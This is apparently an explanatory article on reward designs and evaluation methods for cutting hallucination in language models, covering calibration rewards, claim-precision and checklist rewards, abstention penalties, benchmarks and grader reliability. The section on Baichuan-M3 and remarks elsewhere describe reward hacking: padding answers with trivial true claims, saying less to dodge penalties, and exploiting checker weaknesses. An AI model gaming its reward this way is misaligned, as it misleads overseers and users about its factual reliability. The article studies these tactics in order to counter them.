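|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the best truthfulness score. That score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it gives both equal weight. If wrong answers count three times as much as right ones, the model rewarded for abstaining scores highest, at 3, compared with −2 for the neutral reward and −23 for the negative one.

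### Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

Instead of deciding in training when the model should abstain, a developer can train it to state how confident it is. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts:

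$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model states 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If it states 10%, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01.

For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating $q=p$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. Squaring the error is important because if the reward added $q$ for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one, the model would do best to claim 100% confidence in any answer with a better than even chance of being right.

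The MIT researchers report that RLCR improves both accuracy and calibration. It checks the model's confidence against the known answer, while the corrections Leng and colleagues proposed for RLHF relied on a reward model's scores or raters' preferences.

RLCR does not teach a model to abstain, because a guessed birthday with an honest confidence of 1 in 365 still earns slightly more than zero. The application has to hide answers whose confidence is below some threshold or show users the confidence. The developer can, however, change the threshold later without retraining the model.

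### Precision, detail and relevance in long answers

For long answers, the obvious reward is claim-level precision. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds two terms to it:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{preferred to the original model's answer}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number that a web search supports. The second term rewards detail, so that the model can't raise its precision by writing very little. The third term is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep the answer relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

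The $+1$ in the first term also discourages very short answers. A single true claim scores only 0.5, while a biography with six claims, all true, scores 0.86, the same as one with 18 true claims out of 20. Adding another claim raises this term on average only if the claim's chance of being supported is above $F/(T+1)$. This threshold rises as the answer becomes more accurate.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged the answers against the original model's.

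| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

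The second reward produced the best factuality scores but the worst answers, which the model had padded with true but irrelevant general statements. Relevance was the most useful addition, and the paper's main model uses no detail term. DPO with the same fact-checker reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons.

Checking claims during training takes a lot of computing power. The original fact-checker took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds, using 32 graphics processors for the checks alone. They used the original version for the final test, but did not have people check the results.

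### All-or-nothing rewards and checklists

Binary retrieval-augmented reward, a simpler method from 2025, gives the whole answer a reward of 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds no errors, and 0 otherwise. True statements can't make up for an error, because a single error loses the entire reward. But this discourages long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, a six-claim answer earns the reward 74% of the time and a 20-claim answer only 36% of the time.

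*From Refuse to Richness* tested a similar reward, which was 1 only if a judge found every factual sentence supported. In early runs with a DeepSeek model, answers became much shorter within a few steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers.

Their solution was a checklist for each question, listing the points a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a draft, and a third model merged the two. Some points are required and others optional. If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

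$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if any required point is missing}\\[2mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if all required points are present}\end{cases}$$

An answer with four of five required points scores 0.64, however many optional points it includes. An answer with all five required points and two of five optional ones scores 0.88. This scoring makes it harder to earn credit for side issues than a reward that counts every true claim does.

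The researchers preferred the reward $0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,R_{\text{rel}}$, where $G$ is the all-or-nothing support score and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is a relevance comparison like the one above. Because the terms are added, one unsupported sentence no longer cancels the credit for a thorough answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B. Its last column gives the win rate against a fixed model on creative writing, which was not part of the training.

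| Reward | Answers with no unsupported claims | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 11% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 31% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 21% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 29% |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 38% |

Rewarding only supported claims doubled the share of error-free answers, but the answers covered less and were less well written. Rewarding only coverage had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved every measure, though accuracy rose only modestly. When the trained models wrote biographies from memory, fewer than 1% of their answers were free of unsupported claims, whichever reward was used. A checklist can specify what an answer should cover, but a model that hasn't learned the facts may fill the gaps with guesses.

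### Rewards for individual sentences and reasoning steps

Some methods reward parts of an answer separately. Hu and colleagues describe RLFH, a 2025 method that splits an answer into single statements, judges each one, and turns the judgments into rewards spread through the text.

Li and Ng apply the same idea to a model's reasoning. A checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from Wikipedia. Each sentence gets the answer's GRPO score, but the sign flips if it conflicts with the checker's verdict. For example, a supported sentence in an answer that scores −0.9 gets +0.9, while a false sentence in a successful answer gets a negative score. This prevents training from reinforcing false reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

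With this method, a Qwen2.5 model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 38% to 58%, and its HaluEval score from 48% to 83%. The gains were much smaller when Hu and colleagues tried the method on Qwen3 4B. That model scored 54% on HaluEval, compared with 51% with ordinary GRPO, but its TruthfulQA score was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO.

Hu and colleagues found that models often make mistakes while reasoning about facts they can state correctly when asked directly. They had a larger model find the false step in failed solutions and turn it into a separate question. In nearly 70% of cases with hallucinations, the original model answered that question correctly. The model may get some of these facts right only part of the time, so the surrounding text may not have caused every error. Still, abstaining is a poor remedy for such errors, since the model could have given the right answer.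 The researchers instead rewarded reasoning steps that agreed with the model's other attempts, giving more weight to attempts that reached the right answer. This requires no outside evidence, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) let the model reason freely but choose what to include in its answer. They call this calibration-aware generation. A fact-checker labels each reasoning step reliable or unreliable, depending on the share of its claims that a web search supports. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps. The model is trained by supervised fine-tuning to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer, so the method uses no reward.

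The table compares it with Luo and colleagues' implementations of two of the rewards described above. The scores run from 0 to 100, combine precision with the number of supported claims, and are averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | No training | Precision reward | All-or-nothing reward | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
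| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models. The large gains in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which also used Llama 3.1 8B, may therefore not carry over to other models. Training models to refuse entire questions did far worse, lowering Qwen3 14B's score to 44.2. For a long answer, leaving out the doubtful parts is usually better than refusing to answer.

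After the smaller models were trained further, their calibration-aware answers were 56% to 63% shorter than the originals. The scoring method gives no credit for supported claims beyond a set number, so it may not reflect everything the shorter answers left out. The fact-checking method used for scoring also supplied the training labels.

### How models game a penalty for false claims

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes reward hacking in a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. The usual approach is to add a penalty to the reward for a good medical answer, equal to the share of claims that are false. Baichuan's team identified two ways for a model to reduce the penalty without correcting any errors:

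- **Padding:** An answer with two false claims out of ten has an error rate of 20%. Adding ten easy true statements, such as "regular checkups are important", lowers it to 10%.
- **Saying less:** A short, vague answer contains few claims that could be wrong, but it may leave out what the patient needs to know.

To counter padding, the team groups claims that mean the same thing and counts each group once. It then weights each claim $c$ by how closely it matches the answer's sentences, giving the penalty

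$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_c w(c)\,\mathbb{1}[c\text{ is refuted or uncertain}]}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

where $w(c)$ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The grouping should stop a model from repeating one true fact in different words. The weights look less effective, because a trivial claim closely matches the sentence that states it and so still counts almost fully. A model could probably still dilute its errors with a variety of trivial facts.

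To keep the model from saying too little, the team applies the penalty only to answers that are already good. If $R_{\text{task}}$ is the answer's medical quality from 0 to 1, the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

Less than 1% of the penalty applies at a quality of 0.75, half applies at 0.85, and nearly all of it applies at 0.95. A weak answer can therefore improve without a penalty for each mistake along the way.

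This could create a new problem for a model with many errors. If 30% of its claims are false, improving its quality from 0.75 to 0.95 would lower its total reward from about 0.75 to 0.65. Baichuan's model had a much lower error rate, so improving its quality still increased its reward.

| Training | Medical quality (HealthBench) | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.7% | 3.6% |
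| With the factuality reward | 65.1 | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The new reward nearly halved both kinds of error but lowered quality by about one point. In a separate comparison, an ordinary penalty reduced errors by a similar amount but severely lowered quality. The final test used a stricter version of the training fact-checker.

To save time, the fact-checker reuses earlier verdicts on claims with similar meanings, which avoids about 85% of searches. Baichuan's team acknowledges that the fact-checker can treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dosage, which could be the most important kind of error in medicine.

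### Choosing a penalty

The penalty should reflect what a wrong answer costs the user, relative to what a right one is worth. Suppose a right answer from a company's help assistant saves an employee 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. Then $k$ is 3, and the assistant should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If reading "I don't know" also wastes a minute, abstaining should cost 0.1. With a cost of $a$ for abstaining, the threshold becomes

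$$p > \frac{k-a}{1+k}$$

which is 72.5% in this case.

Training a model to abstain can be justified even when a wrong answer does much less harm than a right answer does good. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues with retrieved documents, the right-or-not reward produced about 8 points more right answers than the three-way reward, but also 29 points more wrong ones. The three-way reward is therefore better whenever the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 27% of the benefit of a right one. Without documents, the threshold is 13%.

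The same reasoning applies to the claims in a long answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, setting the detail weight to 0.1 instead of zero added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones per answer. If every supported claim were useful, this would be worthwhile as long as a false claim did less than about 2.5 times as much harm as a true one did good. The lower win rate suggests that many of the extra claims were not useful, so the threshold would be below 2.5.

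A heavy penalty also requires an accurate checker. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 10% of right answers. With $k=9$, a model that is always right would average a reward of $0.9-0.1\times 9=0$, the same as if it never answered. With $k=1$, it would average 0.8. Before setting a high penalty, a developer should measure how often the checker rejects answers known to be right.

Too heavy a penalty for wrong answers early in training can teach a weak model to abstain on everything, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. A developer can start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, while checking that the model still answers questions it got right before training.

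A developer who needs one model for several uses can state the confidence threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests, and vary the threshold and its matching penalty during training. The prompt could then set the threshold at 90% for a medical application and 30% for a trivia game.

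## Testing whether the training reduced hallucination

A developer can test feedback training by giving the same new questions to the model from before that stage and the model from after it. The main steps are:

1. Before training, set aside some prompts and at least one whole subject.
2. Keep a copy of the model as it was just before feedback training, as the baseline.
3. Run both models with the same instructions, tools and amount of reasoning.
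4. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions or, in long answers, supported and unsupported claims.
5. Compare answers of about the same length.
6. Score the answers with a different checker from the one that supplied the training labels or rewards.
7. Have people audit a sample from each model without telling them which model wrote what.

The last four steps are included because a model can lower its error count by abstaining, writing less, or exploiting weaknesses in the checker used to train it.

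### Choosing the questions

New questions on subjects covered in training test whether the model handles those subjects better, while questions on the subject held out of training test whether it learned something more general, such as when to abstain.

The questions also have to be hard enough. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5's reasoning model with web search correctly answers 95.1% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. About 3% of SimpleQA's entries are probably faulty, so further training could hardly improve that score, but the benchmark is still difficult without search.

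HalluHard is a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims. GPT-5 models can reach an error rate of about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects, even without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5's reasoning model had a hallucination rate of 64.8%. Part of the difference is that, outside programming, HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support it, even if the claim is true.

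The follow-up questions matter because early mistakes can carry over into later answers. Hallucination rates rose in later turns on tasks that required citations, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in its later answers. The rate fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented ones. A real but obscure paper may have left enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. A test built only from made-up names would therefore overstate how well a model recognizes its limits.

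Giving both models identical questions also makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose the baseline gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and the trained model gets 170 wrong, fixing 80 of the baseline's errors and making 50 new ones. The difference of 3 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.1 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

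### Errors as a share of what?

SimpleQA results without web search show how much a hallucination rate depends on its denominator. The first two columns come from OpenAI, and the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly | Wrong, among questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
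| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |

OpenAI's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. It is 40% for the larger GPT-5 model and 26% for the mini. The gap is wider among the questions that each model did not answer correctly, where the larger model gave wrong answers to 89% and the mini to 33%. But the larger model did better on the questions it attempted, getting 42% wrong compared with the mini's 54%.

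False answers as a share of all questions show how often a user will receive a false answer. As a share of attempted questions, they show how far to trust an answer the model gives. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they show how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one.

That last figure can get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 40%, or 20 errors out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on and makes no new errors, its rate rises to 67%, because the same 20 errors are now divided by 30.

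Reporting right, wrong and abstained answers separately lets readers apply their own penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses $k$, the larger GPT-5 model averages $0.55-0.40k$ and the mini $0.22-0.26k$. The mini scores higher only when $k$ is above about 2.4. Both averages are then below zero, so the user would do better not to use either model without search.

The mini GPT-5 model's error rate was 49 percentage points lower than that of o4-mini, the model it replaced, and it answered correctly 2 points less often. The larger GPT-5 model's error rate was only 6 points lower than o3's.

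### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge and abstention for the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so an abstention counts as zero. Like Kalai and colleagues, Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that grading without a penalty for errors encourages models to attempt every question.

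In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. That rate applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but 54% and 88% of the same total would add up to more than 100%. The Decoder reports that the two Gemini 2.5 models also had rates of 88%, so Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly but was just as likely to guess when it couldn't answer correctly.

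Google's models had changed a great deal by late October 2026. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the updated test. Those marked "about" are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
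| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50%. The best net score rose from 13 in late 2025 to 54 in October 2026, although the update had removed questions that were too easy and lowered most models' scores.

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but they would suit different users. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 20 more right and about 20 more wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, Argon scores about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Going from Argon to Carbon nearly tripled the hallucination rate, but per 100 questions it added about 10 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones. Carbon is better on this measure unless a wrong answer loses about four points or more.

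Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. A model that had learned the published answers would do better on those questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.2 points and had a correlation of 0.991, so leaked answers do not seem to explain the scores.

### Checking the grader

Long answers are harder to grade than short ones because they contain many claims, which a language model usually has to check. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used a grading model with web access to check the claims in its answers. People independently judged the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

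That inspection is more informative than the 75%. If 10% of claims are false, a useless grader that approves everything will still agree with a perfect judge 90% of the time. Conversely, a good grader will often disagree with people who miss errors. It is more useful to know what share of false claims the grader flags ($s$) and what share of true claims it wrongly flags ($f$). If the true error rate is $e$, the measured rate is

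$$m = s\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

A grader with the same $s$ and $f$ for both models will usually understate an improvement, because it still raises false alarms on correct output even when there are fewer real errors. For example, if $s=0.8$ and $f=0.02$, true error rates of 10% and 5% would appear as 9.8% and 5.9%, so a 50% reduction would look like a reduction of about 40%.

The more serious problem is a grader that catches a smaller share of the trained model's errors than of the baseline's. Suppose both models have a true error rate of 10% and the grader raises no false alarms. If it catches 80% of the baseline's errors but only 60% of the trained model's, the measured rate falls from 8% to 6% with no real improvement. Wen and colleagues found that preference training made wrong answers harder for people to catch, and a language model used as the grader may have the same difficulty. The audit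 should therefore estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each model.

Graders also need to see enough evidence. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took about ten hours. They agreed on whether the source supported the content for 92.5% of claims. HalluHard's grader, which reads the full text of cited sources, agreed with their consensus on 87.9%. SAFE, an earlier checker that reads only search-result snippets, agreed on 81.8%. With so few answers, that gap could partly be luck, but a snippet can't confirm a detail it leaves out, such as one on page 12 of a PDF.

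A human audit can also show what kinds of errors remain. In audits reported in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Breazeal, 2025), physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than missing knowledge. Training a model to abstain on unfamiliar facts would do little to reduce such errors.

### GPT-5 on real traffic

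The same grader produced the results below, for models with web search available. The figures come from a chart by OpenAI.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The share of claims that were wrong was 26% lower for GPT-5's main model than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for GPT-5 thinking than for o3. The main model also gave 44% fewer answers with at least one major error than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 thinking gave 78% fewer than o3.

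The last column allows a rough check on how much shorter answers contributed to the improvement. GPT-4o made about 1.0 wrong claims per answer, and the main GPT-5 model made about 0.6. If GPT-4o had kept its error rate but written answers as short as the main GPT-5 model's, it would have made about 0.8 wrong claims per answer. Shorter answers could therefore account for a little under half of the fall. For GPT-5 thinking, they could account for only about a fifth.

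The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. From o3 to GPT-5 thinking, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by only 13%, while wrong claims on real traffic fell by 65%. On open-ended prompts from LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI found that GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without search. A developer whose users want long explanations would learn little from SimpleQA alone.

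GPT-5 in its thinking mode also came first in an outside test. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, tested 37 Chinese and American models in a Chinese-language setting for both factual errors and departures from the context.

### Adjusting for length

Longer answers can score better on tests that reward coverage, such as HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6. The adjustment puts Sol ahead, 57.0 to 56.5, because its answers averaged 1,764 characters and GPT-5.5's averaged 2,313.

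Fan and colleagues instead check five randomly chosen claims from each answer. This keeps long answers from dominating the average, but saying less still gives a model some advantage. A model that makes eight safe claims will have a lower error rate than one that makes the same eight plus 30 riskier ones. The developer can control for this by asking both models for answers of a set length, or by comparing only pairs of answers with similar numbers of claims.

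### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. The test measured how often a new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest when the models had little time to reason.

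The test concentrates on questions that have already caused trouble, which makes it efficient but also makes the error rates much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as production rates.

Building a test from a model's past failures can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of questions, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of questions the first model consistently fails, its error rate would be 100%, while the second model's would still be 10%. Using errors flagged in a third model's answers would make the comparison fairer. The developer should also add a random sample of conversations, since users can't flag errors they don't notice. Every flagged conversation in the test should be kept out of the training data.

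The hallucination rates in OpenAI's launch announcement also caused confusion, because OpenAI changed them twice. According to a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), archived copies of the post first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. Later that afternoon, the post gave 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures. Astra's listed rate was therefore 66% or 79% lower than Sol's, depending on when someone read the post.

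OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the test run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. That variation is as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate. The post also reported each model's best score across all reasoning levels, and most people may not use the level that produced it.

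Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card did not even give the number of test items. If the test had 500 independent items, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.8 points. With 5,000, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and sampling alone would be very unlikely to produce a change from 4.2% to 2%. A useful report gives the number of items, the model version and the settings, and explains any later correction.

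### Isolating the effect of feedback

A new release can hallucinate less for many reasons besides better feedback. HalluHard's results from February 2026 show how much some other changes can matter:

| Change | Models | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | GPT-5 nano → GPT-5 | 85.1% → 71.8% |
| Newer release | GPT-5 → GPT-5.2 | 71.8% → 58.8% |
| Reasoning switched on | GPT-5.2 | 58.8% → 53.8% |
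| Web search added | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% → 38.2% |
| Web search added | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Adding web search to Claude Opus 4.5 halved its hallucination rate. Breazeal reports that asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its accuracy on medical hallucination tests from 87.6% to more than 97%.

Developers often make several such changes at once. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models both to search more effectively and to make fewer errors from memory. For Astra, it describes alignment changes that ranged from what went into the pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. The system cards are good evidence that the newer products make fewer errors on OpenAI's tests, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from comparisons, critiques or a penalty for wrong answers. Gemini's hallucination rate seems to have fallen because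 the model guesses less often. Feedback could produce that change, but the AA-Omniscience scores don't show how Google achieved it.

To isolate the effect, a developer has to start several training runs from the same model, with the same prompts and computing budget, and change only the feedback:

| Run | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | The starting error rate |
| Same prompts, feedback labels shuffled at random | The effect of extra training without useful feedback |
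| Accuracy comparisons | The effect of the labels |
| Same comparisons, plus critiques | What the critiques add |

Researchers can easily forget to include a run with shuffled labels, which matters because further training can make answers shorter or more cautious even when the labels contain no information about truth. In the experiment with Mistral biographies, training on randomly chosen claims from the model's own answers produced about half of the total improvement.

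Each run should also be repeated with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training examples. If the error rate ranges from 18% to 22% across three runs with identical feedback, a 19% error rate in a single run with critiques is no evidence that the critiques helped.

Companies can run controlled experiments as well as compare finished models. OpenAI reported both for safe completions, its method of training a model on the safety of its answers instead of training it to refuse whole categories of request. But its published hallucination results for GPT-5 compare only finished models.
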